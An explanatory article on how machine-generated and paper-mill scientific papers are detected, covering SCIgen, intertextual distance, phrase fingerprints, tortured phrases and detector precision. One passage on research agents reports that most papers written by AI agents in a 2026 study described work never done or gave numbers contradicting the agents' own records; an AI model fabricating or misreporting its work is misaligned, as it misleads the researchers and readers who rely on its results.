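# What a decade of catching machine-generated scientific papers teaches about detecting AI text

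## How do machine-generated papers reach scientific journals?

Machine-generated scientific papers are research articles whose text a computer program wrote or rewrote. The program, called a generator, can be a simple set of sentence templates or a language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to write fluent prose on request. Large scholarly publishers have been finding such papers in their catalogues for more than a decade. Some began as tests of publishers' quality control, while others helped researchers who needed publications on their record. A trade has grown up to supply these researchers with papers.

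### From manuscript to database

A researcher submits a manuscript to a journal. An editor, usually a working scientist with another job, either rejects it or sends it out for peer review, in which a few specialists in the same field report on whether the methods and conclusions are sound. The editor then decides whether to publish it, and many journals charge the authors a fee on acceptance.

Peer review can stop weak research but is a poor check against fraud. Reviewers are volunteers who typically assume the research took place, according to The Conversation's *Fake papers are contaminating the world's scientific literature* (2025), a six-month investigation by a journalist and two computer scientists. Editors have little time to look for fraud. Jillian Goldfarb, a chemical engineer who edited the journal *Fuel* until 2023, told the investigators she had been assessing more than 50 papers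 a day. Worldwide, journals and conferences publish about 119,000 papers a week.

A journal's editors have even less control over special issues, which are collections of papers on one theme. The journal usually hands a special issue to a guest editor from outside its regular staff, who invites the papers and often picks the reviewers. A good guest editor brings expertise that the journal lacks, but a corrupt or careless one can let through a whole batch of bad papers. This is how Hindawi, a division of the publisher Wiley, came to publish thousands of papers that it later retracted.

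Conference proceedings, the collected papers of a single meeting, are another way in. In computer science, the top conferences are the most prestigious places to publish (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*), and the smaller workshops attached to them set a lower bar. Standards vary widely among less prestigious conferences. The website of a 2013 engineering conference in Chengdu promised that every manuscript would be reviewed, but the proceedings included a computer-generated paper with the stated aim of disproving that "spreadsheets can be made knowledge-based, empathic, and compact", a line quoted in Gizmodo's *Over 120 Spoof Papers Withdrawn*.

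After publication, a paper enters indexing databases, the best known of which are Scopus and Web of Science. These searchable catalogues cover journals and proceedings that have met their selection criteria, and many universities count only the publications and citations listed in these databases. A database can delist a journal that publishes too many compromised papers, which is a serious commercial threat to the publisher.

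A publisher that loses confidence in a paper can retract it by publishing a formal notice that readers should no longer rely on it. The article normally stays online with "Retracted" marked across it. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body that advises journals, revised its retraction guidance in 2025. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that COPE wants notices to be free to read and to appear as soon as possible after the editor is convinced that a retraction is needed. In a silent removal, the publisher deletes the page without giving a reason. People who have cited or downloaded the paper get no warning, and outsiders can count such removals only if somebody kept a record of the deleted papers.

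### Who wants fake papers, and what a paper mill sells

Universities and research funders have long made regular publication a condition of promotion and job security. According to The Conversation, this pressure is most damaging in emerging economies, where governments push hard for publications and money for real research is short. Citations in other papers also count towards a researcher's career. Someone who buys a fake paper can benefit even if nobody reads it, because its reference list can cite the buyer's other articles.

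Publishers also have a financial interest in accepting papers, because rejecting one can mean losing thousands of dollars in fees. Some may look for reviewers who are likely to recommend acceptance. Goldfarb resigned from *Fuel*, complaining that its publisher, Elsevier, had failed to act on dozens of suspect papers she had flagged. Elsevier replied that it takes misconduct claims seriously and was investigating hers.

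Businesses called paper mills meet this demand. COPE (2020) describes them as profit-oriented, unofficial and potentially illegal organisations that produce and sell fraudulent manuscripts, and that may also submit them to journals and sell authorship once an article is accepted. Some mills also invent reviewers who impersonate real scientists. Others bribe editors or plant their own people on editorial boards.

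Paper mills' prices are fairly public. Richardson, Hong and Abalkina (2026), in *BuyTheBy*, gathered 18,710 adverts posted between March 2020 and April 2026 by seven mills based in countries from India to Latvia. The median asking price was $788 for the first-author place on an article and $420 for the fifth. First-author prices ranged from $57 to more than $5,600. Two of the mills also sold authorship of textbooks, and one of those offered places on patents. To judge by the adverts, customers are buying the index entry more than the journal, since 12,012 adverts mentioned Scopus and 5,136 mentioned Web of Science, while four of the seven mills never named the target journal. Richardson and colleagues chose mills whose adverts were easy to collect, so the medians may not describe the whole market.

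At those medians, five places on one paper would bring in about $3,000. One mill offered an editor that much for each paper accepted, according to a 2024 investigation that Richardson and colleagues cite. Mills that pay bribes on that scale presumably charge well above the median.

Some of the advertised papers get published. According to Research Information's *Paper mills expose global market for authorship fraud, Nature analysis finds*, journalists at *Nature* checked more than 600 of the adverts, covering around 400 articles, and found 53 published papers with matching titles. Journals had retracted five of them. The true number of published papers is probably higher, since mills are known to change an article's text after advertising it.

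### Four things that are easy to confuse

Wholly generated nonsense, such as the spreadsheet paper from Chengdu, consists of grammatical sentences with no research behind them. Anyone who knows the subject can see from one paragraph that something is wrong, so the publication of such a paper is mainly evidence that nobody competent read it.

Some machine-generated papers contain disguised text copied from a real article. Plagiarism checkers catch passages that match earlier publications, so the plagiarist runs the copied text through a spinner, a tool that replaces words with synonyms. *Guillaume Cabanac tracks fake science* (Hautemulle, 2022) gives the example of "kidney failure" becoming "kidney disappointment." The research in the original article may have been sound.

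Fabricated research is harder to spot when the prose is normal. Frank Cackowski and Steven Zielske, cancer researchers in Detroit, ran experiments to follow up a 2018 paper that linked a little-known molecule to chemical reactions they were studying in prostate cancer. They found no link. Zielske then noticed that two of the paper's graphs, supposedly showing different cell lines, were identical, and the journal withdrew the paper for falsified material. The evidence against the paper was in its data, and the paper would have been just as false whether a person or a machine had written it.

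Sound research written with AI help can be legitimate. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a system that automated parts of a study on training neural networks. Human researchers checked the work, edited the manuscript and took responsibility for its claims. After outside review, the manuscript was accepted at ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that an AI system cannot be an author because nobody can hold it morally responsible, and that the scientists using it must oversee it, disclose what it did and answer for the result. COPE's 2025 guidance counts undisclosed AI involvement as a form of misrepresentation that can justify retraction, even when the paper's data are good.

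Finding that a paper is machine-written is separate from finding that it is fraudulent. Software that recognises a language model's prose might flag an honest paper whose authors used a model to polish their English, but it would have no basis for flagging a fabricated cancer study that a person wrote.

### The investigators and their measures

Large publishers employ research-integrity teams. At Taylor & Francis, editors referred 175 ethics cases to the team in 2019, none of which concerned paper mills. In 2023 there were almost 4,000 cases, and half concerned paper mills. Some of that rise must come from looking harder, but the team still has more cases to handle.

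Academic researchers build many of the search tools. The most prominent are Guillaume Cabanac in Toulouse and Cyril Labbé in Grenoble, both computer scientists, whose Problematic Paper Screener searches 130 million publications every week. A loose group of volunteers around them, about fifty people in 2022 by Hautemulle's count, looks for new warning signs and reports suspect articles on PubPeer, a website where scientists can comment on published papers, anonymously if they wish. Zielske first raised the identical graphs there. PubPeer comments have no formal force, because only the journal can retract a paper.

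Much of this work relies on detectors, programs that score a text for signs that a machine wrote it. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 submissions, 20 of them machine-generated, and a detector flags 65 papers, of which 16 are machine-generated and 49 were written by people.

- The base rate is the share of all papers examined that are of the kind sought: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.
- Recall is the share of the papers sought that the detector flags: 16 of 20, or 80%.
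- The false positive rate is the share of innocent papers that the detector flags: 49 of 980, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged papers that really are what the detector looks for: 16 of 65, or about 25%.

Three out of four accusations in this example would be wrong, even though the detector wrongly flags only one genuine paper in twenty, because only 2% of the papers are fake. That share is realistic, since publishers estimate that about 2% of submissions to most journals are fake. An analysis of 53,000 submissions to six publishers found that the share of suspect papers ranged from 2% to 46% across journals. If 46% of submissions were fake, about 93% of the same detector's accusations would be correct.

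Precision is easier to measure than recall because people can read the flagged papers and check whether each was flagged correctly. *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature*, by Cabanac and Labbé, reports 83.6% precision for a detector of template-written nonsense. Hautemulle reports at least 98% for papers containing at least two spinner-made phrases. Measuring recall across the whole literature would require a complete list of the papers sought, including those that nobody has noticed.

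### Generators since 2005

In 2005 three MIT graduate students wrote SCIgen, a program that fills sentence templates at random, to test how carefully publishers check the papers they accept. Nine years later, Physics Today's *More than 120 fake science papers removed from databases* (2014) reported that the publishers Springer and IEEE were removing about 120 computer-generated papers from their databases.

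By about 2020, spinners were the larger problem. The Problematic Paper Screener found 416 papers from 2018 with at least two telltale phrases, 1,135 from 2020 and more than 1,500 from 2021.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone could generate fluent text on any subject. In *Problematic Paper Screener*, Cabanac (2025) counted more than 70 papers containing leftovers such as "Regenerate Response", a label from ChatGPT's interface. Their authors had pasted in the output without reading it. The count excludes machine-generated papers whose authors removed these leftovers.

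AI agents that can plan a study, write and run the code, and draft the paper followed from 2024. In 2025, Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers by one such system, The AI Scientist, for peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were machine-generated, but not which ones. One of the three papers scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as planned. People had selected the three from a larger set of the system's papers, and the workshop was less selective than the main conference, accepting 70% of submissions compared with 32%. The team judged none of the three good enough for the main conference.

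Newer agents are far more capable. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gave Google's system 107 problems from published machine-learning research, and the system improved on the human result in 86 of them. It also wrote the papers, though only AI reviewers scored their quality. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had nine agents write 15 follow-up papers each, on research directions proposed by scientists, most of them from US national laboratories. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, passed on 11 of its 15 papers, but the same model also did the grading, so its lead deserves some caution. An agent can evidently fabricate research in normal prose without any person intending fraud.

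Careful record-keeping seems to help make machine-generated findings reproducible. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 936 agents wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks and kept a ledger linking reported numbers to the files behind them. Audits reproduced every headline claim they tested, but the agents' own journal flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions.

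The number of papers is also rising. arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, received about 9,900 submissions in September 2016 and 40,400 in September 2026 (Torres, *No. 028*, 2026). arXiv blamed AI for the growth and limited each submitter to two papers a month. Submissions still rose to 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

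## How were papers from the first generators caught?

Investigators caught SCIgen papers in two ways. Cyril Labbé compared the vocabulary of published papers with that of known SCIgen output, and some years later he and Guillaume Cabanac searched the literature for sentences that only SCIgen would produce. Both methods work because SCIgen builds every paper from the same stock of templates.

### How SCIgen writes a paper

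Jeremy Stribling, Max Krohn and Dan Aguayo wrote SCIgen in a week or two between class projects, according to MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory where they were students. The idea came from an essay generator at SparkNotes, an online study guide that Krohn had co-founded. Their aim, according to the program's home page, MIT CSAIL's *SCIgen*, was "to maximize amusement, rather than coherence".

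SCIgen's sentence templates form a probabilistic context-free grammar, in which each way of filling a slot has a fixed probability. Here is a cut-down version with three rules, adapted from SCIgen's own:

1. SENTENCE → The implications of ADJECTIVE NOUN have been far-reaching.
2. ADJECTIVE → omniscient, introspective, peer-to-peer or ambimorphic (probability 1/4 each)
3. NOUN → archetypes or modalities (probability 1/2 each)

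The program starts with SENTENCE and keeps replacing the words in capitals until none are left. One run might produce "The implications of introspective modalities have been far-reaching." The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of the choices that produced it, here 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. This grammar can produce eight different sentences, all of which contain "The implications of" and "have been far-reaching".

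The real grammar is much larger and has more layers. Its rule for a paper lists a title, an abstract, an introduction and so on, through to the bibliography. Its rule for an introduction includes an opening sentence, for which SCIgen has several templates. One begins "Many PEOPLE would agree that, had it not been for", and SCIgen replaces PEOPLE with a word such as "steganographers", "futurists" or "cyberneticists". SCIgen also draws graphs and invents references. The grammar is "context-free", meaning that the program fills each slot without regard to the words around it, which is why the sentences are grammatical but do not add up to an argument.

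Labbé, Labbé and Portet point out in *Detection of computer generated papers in scientific literature* that much of a SCIgen paper is human writing. The three students behind SCIgen wrote the templates by hand, and the computer only shuffles them. It can produce an enormous number of different papers, but they all draw on the same sentences and word lists.

### From prank to padding

The students targeted WMSCI, a conference that had been spamming researchers with invitations. In April 2005 it accepted one of their two SCIgen papers, "Rooter: A Methodology for the Typical Unification of Access Points and Redundancy", and rejected the other. The students then raised $2,401.43 from 165 donors in 72 hours, travelled to Orlando and held their own session of randomly generated talks in the conference hotel. The engineering society IEEE withdrew its sponsorship of WMSCI.

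WMSCI had accepted "Rooter" as a non-reviewed paper, so the prank was a weaker test of peer review than its fame suggests. It showed that the conference would accept a paper nobody had read. The prank's lasting effect came from the software, which the students put online for anyone to use. Ten years later the site still had 600,000 page views a year, and computer science students were emailing the creators links to papers they had slipped into conferences.

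In 2010, Labbé used a modified SCIgen to show that nonsense papers could also build a scientist's reputation. He invented a scientist, Ike Antkare, and created 101 documents under that name that cited one another. The citations were meant to raise Antkare's h-index, a common measure of a researcher's standing. A scientist has an h-index of h if h of their papers have at least h citations each. If each of 101 papers cites the other 100, every paper has 100 citations and the author's h-index is 100, even if nobody else cites them. Google Scholar, a free search engine that gathers papers from the web automatically, counted the citations, which made Antkare what Labbé and colleagues called "one of the most highly cited scientists of the modern world".

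Labbé and Labbé (2013), in *Duplicate and fake publications in the scientific literature*, also found fake papers in databases that charge for access and take their records from established publishers, including IEEE's own database, IEEE Xplore. Labbé (2019), in *Analyse automatique d'articles scientifiques*, describes a 2009 conference on service science whose proceedings held 150 papers, four of them written by SCIgen and one a duplicate. Scopus and Web of Science both indexed the proceedings. The conference's official acceptance rate was 28%, which would make it more selective than the leading machine-learning conference at which Yamada and colleagues tested The AI Scientist, but an acceptance rate is a poor measure of selectivity if nobody reads the submissions.

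The people behind these papers were mostly not pranksters. Springer contacted authors whose SCIgen papers it had published, and those it reached said they had not intended a hoax. According to the statement quoted in Retraction Watch's *Springer fake paper tally up to 18* (2014), they seem to have wanted longer publication lists and better standing at their institutions. Others wanted citations. SCIgen makes up its references, but *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature* found published SCIgen papers whose bibliographies had been edited to list genuine articles, and those citations counted even though the text was worthless.

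### Measuring how far apart two texts are

Labbé's detection method measures the intertextual distance between two papers, which is roughly the share of words they do not have in common. Dominique Labbé had earlier used it for authorship attribution, the study of who wrote a text. For two texts A and B of equal length, the formula is

D(A, B) = Σ |F(A) − F(B)| / (N(A) + N(B))

where F is the number of times a given word occurs in each text, N is the text's total number of words, and the sum runs over every word that appears in either text. Take the sentences "the system uses the cache" and "the system needs the index":

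| Word | First sentence | Second sentence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| system | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| uses | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| cache | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| needs | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| index | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The differences add up to 4 and the combined length is 10 words, so the distance is 4/10 = 0.4, which means the sentences share 60% of their words. The distance ranges from 0, for identical word counts, to 1, for no words in common.

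Real papers differ in length, so the method first scales down the word counts of the longer one. If B has twice as many words as A, every count in B is halved. Word order doesn't affect the distance, so "the cache uses the system" is at distance 0 from the first sentence above, although it means something else.

The distance between two texts depends most on genre, then on author, subject and period. Two computer science papers therefore tend to be some way apart unless the same person wrote both on the same topic. SCIgen papers are close together because, whatever name is on the title page, they share the vocabulary of a single "author" who always writes about the same subject.

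The detector therefore measures a suspect paper's distance from every paper in a collection of known SCIgen texts, and flags the paper if the smallest distance falls below a set threshold. Labbé's 2019 slides put the risk of error at less than one in 100,000. The collection is easy to build because anyone can run SCIgen and save the output.

Labbé, Labbé and Portet examined why the rule works by comparing 12 SCIgen papers with 12 real computer science papers. The average distance between the two groups was 0.62, well outside the range they would expect between human authors writing in the same genre and period. SCIgen also had a smaller vocabulary, averaging 1,539 different words in stretches of 10,000, compared with 2,178 for the scientists. Mathgen, an adaptation of SCIgen that generates mathematics papers, used only 1,254.

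SCIgen's sentences were also shorter, averaging 13.7 words to the scientists' 17.3. The spread was more revealing than the average, because SCIgen's sentence lengths clustered symmetrically around the middle, while the scientists wrote many short sentences and some very long ones. Twenty-four papers is a small sample, but these differences are large and follow directly from how the program works.

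The researchers sorted a mixed set of texts using hierarchical clustering. The software joins the two closest texts into a group, calculates the group's average distance from each of the others, and repeats until all the texts belong to one tree. For example, if texts A and B are joined and are 0.3 and 0.4 from text C, the pair is 0.35 from C. The SCIgen papers ended up on one branch and the human papers on another.

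The same method failed on text from a Markov chain, a program that picks each word based only on the word or few words before it, using frequencies counted in real text. In Tony Blair's speeches as prime minister, for example, "people" follows 69 of the 246 uses of "majority of", so a chain that looks back two words would pick "people" after that phrase 28% of the time. Labbé and colleagues tested two texts from a chain trained on Barack Obama's State of the Union addresses. One includes the phrase "extend tax credits to drink, honey". No reader would mistake it for a real speech, but the clustering placed both texts among the five real addresses. Measures that count shared words and word sequences failed in the same way.

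Intertextual distance failed here because it compares only word proportions, and a Markov chain uses words in about the same proportions as the text it learned from. Two fake speeches are thin evidence about scientific papers, but the reasoning applies to any generator that learns its vocabulary from human writing. Labbé and colleagues noted that the software could miss Markov chain text that a reader would spot, but it caught SCIgen papers that could fool an inattentive reader. Language models also learn from human writing, and their output makes sense, so neither the software nor a reader can be relied on to catch it.

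### The 2014 withdrawals and what followed

Labbé found more than 100 SCIgen papers in IEEE's database and 16 in Springer's by measuring the distance between texts and clustering them. The publishers' withdrawals became public in February 2014.

Accounts of the affair give either 16 or 18 papers for Springer because the count grew. Springer's *Update on SCIgen-generated papers in conference proceedings* (2014) says that the publisher heard about 16 papers on 11 February and had found two more by April, for a final total of 18. Labbé's 2019 slides list 120 retracted or deleted papers for IEEE, and one paper that Elsevier had accepted but not yet published.

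Springer first announced that it would delete the generated papers it had published, because they were obvious nonsense and it wanted them gone quickly. Three weeks later it retracted them instead, which left a notice in place of each paper and kept the page numbering of the proceedings intact.

Readers could have noticed some of these papers without software. One was called "Application of Amphibious Technology in the ReutoMail". Another, on neural networks and randomized algorithms, listed authors from a department of art and design, a chemical college and a college of business administration. All the papers had come through conferences, where Springer relied on outside organisers to run peer review. In response, Springer set stricter minimum requirements for new proceedings and monitored their peer review more closely.

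Springer also paid for a doctoral student, Tien Nguyen, to work on detection in Labbé's team. This work led to SciDetect, which Springer announced in March 2015 in *SciDetect discovers fake scientific papers*. The program compares a manuscript with a collection of fake papers from SCIgen, Mathgen and Physgen, a version for physics, and reports whether all or part of it looks generated. Users can adjust the thresholds. Springer built SciDetect into its own production process and released the code so that other publishers could use it for free.

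SciDetect can learn to recognise a new generator if someone adds samples of its output, but first someone has to know the generator exists. It was also not built to find the other kinds of fraud that were spreading at the time. Labbé's slides list paper mills, the sale of authorship and rings of authors who review one another's papers among the problems it does not address.

The preprint server arXiv had its own screen, which used only stop words, the very common words such as "the", "of" and "and" that many text-analysis programs discard. Authors choose these words with little thought, and their proportions vary less with the subject than those of technical terms, so a paper with unusual proportions stands out. In 2019 Labbé reported that arXiv's computer science section contained no SCIgen papers. But a paper from another generator, Mathgen, reached the server in October 2022, according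 to Labbé's *Détection d'articles scientifiques générés automatiquement* (2024).

Other publishers could have caught such papers with the free software, but some didn't. In 2021 IOP Publishing retracted five papers from a conference series on earth and environmental science. They had appeared between 2018 and 2020, at least three years after SciDetect's release. IOP initially found that SCIgen had written some and Mathgen others. "Neural Networks Considered Harmful", one of the five, stated that "experts shockingly desire the visualization of model checking". An outside whistleblower reported the papers, according to Retraction Watch, and IOP asked Labbé for advice. IOP said it was investigating why the conference had missed them.

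A reader commenting on that article copied a phrase from one of the five papers into Google. The search brought up known SCIgen papers and several others that nobody had retracted.

### Searching for SCIgen's own sentences

Cabanac and Labbé had turned the same idea into a systematic search. Measuring distance requires the full text of every paper being checked, and outsiders don't have that for most of the literature. A phrase search requires only a search engine that has indexed the full texts, such as the one offered by Dimensions, a commercial database of scholarly publications.

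Researchers picked out fingerprints by hand from SCIgen's code. A fingerprint is a word sequence so characteristic of one generator that finding it makes a paper suspect. *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2022) gives the example "though many skeptics said it couldn't be done". Where a template has a slot in the middle, the query combines the fixed words on both sides of it. For example, the opening sentence about steganographers becomes a search for papers that contain both "would agree that, had it not been for" and "might never have occurred". Software sends the queries to the Dimensions database, and people read the results to decide whether the papers are genuine.

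A single fingerprint finds only some of the papers because SCIgen chooses among its templates at random. Problematic Paper Screener's *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature* lists 257 fingerprints for SCIgen and the number of papers each one retrieves. The phrase "this may or may not actually hold in reality" retrieves the most, 109, which is well under half of the known SCIgen papers.

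Searching for several fingerprints together finds far more papers. Each of the ten most productive retrieves at least 73 papers, more than a quarter of the 264 SCIgen papers that the screener had listed by October 2021. If ten phrases each occurred independently in a quarter of SCIgen papers, only about 6% of the papers would contain none of them (0.75^10). Adding the other 247 fingerprints reduces the share missed further, at least among papers that keep SCIgen's sentences unchanged.

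The 2021 study found 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers. Publishers had retracted or removed only 46 of them, so most of the papers withdrawn in 2014 cannot be among the 243. The 2014 clean-up had missed many of these papers, or conferences had kept accepting new ones. The IOP papers show that conferences had kept accepting them.

Cabanac and Labbé estimated that there were 75 SCIgen papers per million in information and computing sciences. About five in six of the papers flagged by the fingerprint search were correctly identified (83.6% precision), which is impressive when fakes are so rare. At that base rate, the detector in the earlier example, which wrongly flagged one genuine paper in twenty, would be right about only one in 830 of the papers it flagged. If the fingerprint search's precision in computing was similar to the overall figure, it wrongly flagged roughly 15 genuine papers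 per million, close to the one in 100,000 that Labbé gives for the distance method.

Even so, one flagged paper in six was not a SCIgen paper. An article about SCIgen that quotes its output will match a fingerprint, for example, so a person has to check each match, which takes time. By October 2021 the screener listed 2,088 suspect papers of all kinds, most of them for tortured phrases, and nobody had yet assessed 1,344 of them.

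The study's recall is unknown, and the estimate of 75 per million is best read as a minimum. Dimensions does not index every paper, and the search would miss a SCIgen paper if an author had rewritten enough of the template sentences to remove the fingerprints.

The two methods also suit different cases. Distance depends on the vocabulary of the whole document, so a generated paragraph inside a long genuine paper would barely change the result. A fingerprint search can find that paragraph from one unaltered sentence. But changing a few words is enough to stop a fingerprint from matching, and hardly affects a distance based on several thousand words.

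### Why SCIgen was the easiest case

SCIgen's code is public, so investigators could read every sentence it was able to write and generate as many confirmed examples as they liked for comparison. People padding their CVs kept using the old program, so the signs that identified its papers did not go out of date. A search for "Motorola bag telephone", a portable phone from before SCIgen was written, finds forty papers.

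The students' jokes also made the papers easier to catch, because many of the templates contain statements that no researcher would put in a paper. One is that the data prove "four years of hard work were wasted on this project", and a search for it retrieves 68 papers.

Mathgen papers are harder to identify because their templates are less odd. Phrases such as "This is a contradiction" and "The converse is obvious" also appear in thousands of genuine proofs. The screener therefore searches for three such phrases in the same paper, using 5,737 combinations for Mathgen compared with 257 fingerprints for SCIgen. By October 2021 it had listed only 11 Mathgen papers. Even an unusual phrase can retrieve genuine papers. The screener searches for "The Great White Brotherhood" because a program that writes mock-postmodern essays uses it, but the phrase is also a term from esoteric religion, and most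 of the 89 papers it retrieves are probably genuine.

SCIgen papers were also easy to confirm, because the nonsense is obvious to a computer scientist. With a private generator, investigators would have no code to read and would have to infer its patterns from papers they had already caught. If its output also made sense, they often couldn't tell from the text whether a suspected paper was generated.

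## What do tortured phrases reveal?

A tortured phrase is a nonsensical substitute for an established technical term. It usually means somebody used a spinner to disguise copied text. The code of Spinbot, one such tool, is private, so investigators cannot read its word lists as they read SCIgen's templates. But they can paste a technical term into its website and see what comes out.

### How a spinner breaks a technical term

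A spinner looks up words in a thesaurus and swaps some of them. Everyday sentences can survive this. Martel, Lentschat and Labbé (2024), in *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature*, give the example of "The cat is eating its food", which might become "The feline is savoring its meal". Technical terms rarely survive, because their words have a fixed meaning only in combination. Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021), in *Tortured phrases*, list these four among many others from published papers:

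| Established term | What it means | Tortured phrase |
|---|---|---|
| random forest | a machine learning method that combines many decision trees | irregular timberland |
| signal to noise | the strength of a signal relative to background interference | flag to clamor |
| naïve Bayes | a statistical classifier that treats its clues as unrelated | innocent Bayes |
| central processing unit | a computer's main chip | focal preparing unit |

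"Naïve" here describes a simplifying assumption in the statistics, but the spinner treats it as a character trait.

Spinbot's output varies from one run to the next, so it can reword a single term in many ways. "Big data" becomes "enormous data", "huge data" or "large data". For "signal to noise", Cabanac and colleagues found five words in the first position and three in the last, which makes 15 combinations, 14 of them wrong. Still, the same phrases recur in unrelated papers. This may be because the vocabulary in such tools is mostly stable. Martel and colleagues cite an estimate that about 94% of it does not regularly change.

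Cabanac and colleagues reproduced the tortured phrases by feeding the correct terms on their list to Spinbot, a website that had by then been rewriting text for a decade. It was free for up to 10,000 characters at a time, and a version without advertisements cost $10 a month.

Authors often defend the phrases as regional or personal style, according to Guillaume Cabanac, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases have been around longer*. Besançon (2025), in *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"*, answers that people writing in a second language may produce awkward sentences, but they know the terms of their own field. Some authors also argue that the substitutions are good for "minimizing direct textual matches with existing literature", which comes close to admitting that they reworded copied text to avoid detection.

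### From a phrase to a PubPeer comment

The Problematic Paper Screener uses each tortured phrase as a fingerprint and searches for it in the full texts that Dimensions has indexed, much as it does with SCIgen's sentences. Some queries combine two phrases, such as the one for "profound learning", which also requires the correct term, "deep learning", to appear in the same paper. Others allow gaps between words, so a search for "128" and "pieces" within five words of each other finds spun versions of "128 bits".

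A single match is weak evidence. "Brain organization" is on the list because spinners produce it from "neural network", but neuroscientists have good reason to use the phrase. It retrieves 25,353 papers, according to the Problematic Paper Screener. "Surface region", a spun version of "surface area", retrieves 38,686 even though the query requires both terms.

The screener therefore flags a paper only if it contains at least five listed phrases, or one that is obviously tortured, such as "sign to clamor". In June 2026 only 3% of the papers with at least one listed phrase met that test, according to the Problematic Paper Screener's *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector*. Since the screener was flagging roughly 26,000 papers in 2026, close to 900,000 must have contained at least one listed phrase, and most of those are presumably innocent.

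A person then reads the flagged paper, extracts the suspicious passages, checks whether anyone has already reported the paper on PubPeer, and posts a comment there. *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (Clausse, Badalova and colleagues, 2025) describes this routine.

Readers also suggest new fingerprints. The screener's administrators review these suggestions, check every PubPeer post for more, and add the phrases that seem least likely to appear in legitimate papers. The Problematic Paper Screener's *Frequently Asked Questions* names twelve publishers that use the screener or its list, including Elsevier, IEEE and Springer Nature.

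The list has grown quickly. *Year after year* (Swart and Cabanac, 2023) puts it at about 4,000 phrases, including "glucose bigotry" for "glucose intolerance". The newest count of flagged papers, in the Problematic Paper Screener's *Retraction Rate of the Tortured Articles* (updated 21 September 2026), is about 26,300 for the first 50 publishers listed. The other 18 appear to add only a few hundred.

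| Date | Listed phrases | Flagged papers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 276 | 1,694 | Cabanac and colleagues |
| October 2023 | about 4,000 | 11,945 | Swart and Cabanac; Martel and colleagues |
| Early 2025 | 6,545 | 18,582 | Clausse and colleagues |
| 2026 | more than 8,000 (February) | about 26,300 (September) | Retraction Watch; Problematic Paper Screener |

These totals are a poor measure of how fast the problem is growing. Searching for a newly identified phrase can turn up papers that are years old. The threshold also rose from two phrases per paper for the 2022 figures to five for the "nearly 19,000" papers that Cabanac reported in January 2025.

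IEEE, Springer Nature and Elsevier together published about two-thirds of the papers flagged as of September 2026. They are among the largest publishers, so the totals do not show that they are more careless than others.

### The case of Microprocessors and Microsystems

In May 2021 Cabanac and colleagues searched Dimensions for the 30 tortured phrases they had listed so far. Elsevier's *Microprocessors and Microsystems* had the most matches of any journal. The team collected the records of 1,078 articles it had published between February 2018 and June 2021, and found that the journal had changed abruptly.

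In the volumes of 2018 to 2020, the mean time from submission to acceptance was 202 days. In early 2021 it was 42 days, and the median had fallen from 161 days to 25. The journal was also publishing nearly three times as many papers as a year earlier. Papers moved through the process in large groups. One group of thirty arrived on 22 or 23 November 2020, came back revised on 9 or 10 December and was accepted on 14 or 15 December. All but four of the thirty were in special issues that were missing from the journal's online list of special issues.

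Of the 404 papers that the journal accepted in under 30 days, 394 had authors in mainland China, compared with 58 of the 615 papers that took more than 40 days.

The team suspected that the odd wording came from automatic translation or a language model. To investigate, they used a detector that OpenAI had released with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. The detector's score, from 0 to 1, estimates the probability that a machine generated the text. OpenAI had reported about 95% accuracy on GPT-2's output, but no false positive rate.

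The suspect group consisted of 389 articles from early 2021 that the journal had accepted in under 30 days. The team ran the detector on their abstracts, then on five groups for comparison:

| Abstracts | Number | Share scoring 0.9 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect group | 389 | 81% |
| Earlier papers in the same journal, accepted after 41 days or more | 50 | 16% |
| Papers on similar topics in journals of SIAM, a society for applied mathematics | 50 | 0% |
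| The same SIAM abstracts after translation into Chinese and back | 50 | 20% |
| Abstracts from a Chinese journal after translation into English | 50 | 36% |
| Elsevier articles from 2021 in all subjects | 139,236 | 3% |

Machine translation seems to explain only part of the suspect papers' high scores. It was the obvious innocent explanation, since almost all of the papers were written in China, and it clearly does raise the score. The SIAM abstracts at 0% and those at 20% differed only in whether they had been through Google Translate. But the translated Chinese abstracts reached 0.9 less than half as often as the suspect ones.

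Fifty abstracts is a small sample, so the team calculated how far each group's figures could be from the true ones. The margin of error is

ε = √(ln(2/α) / 2N)

where N is the number of abstracts and α is the accepted risk of error for one group. The team set α at 1/120, which keeps the combined risk for all six groups to 5%. The margin is about 8 percentage points for 389 abstracts and 23 points for 50. The true share for the suspect group should therefore be at least 73%, and for translated Chinese abstracts at most 59%.

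The formula assumes that the scores within a group are independent. That is doubtful if one paper mill wrote many of the abstracts, but the gap is wide enough to allow for some error.

### Why the scores could not convict a paper

Suppose an editor took 100 of the suspect abstracts and 100 honest translations from Chinese, and made an accusation about every abstract that scored 0.9 or above. The editor would make 117 accusations, 81 about suspect abstracts and 36 about translations. Even if every suspect paper was fraudulent, nearly a third of the accusations would fall on people who had only used Google Translate.

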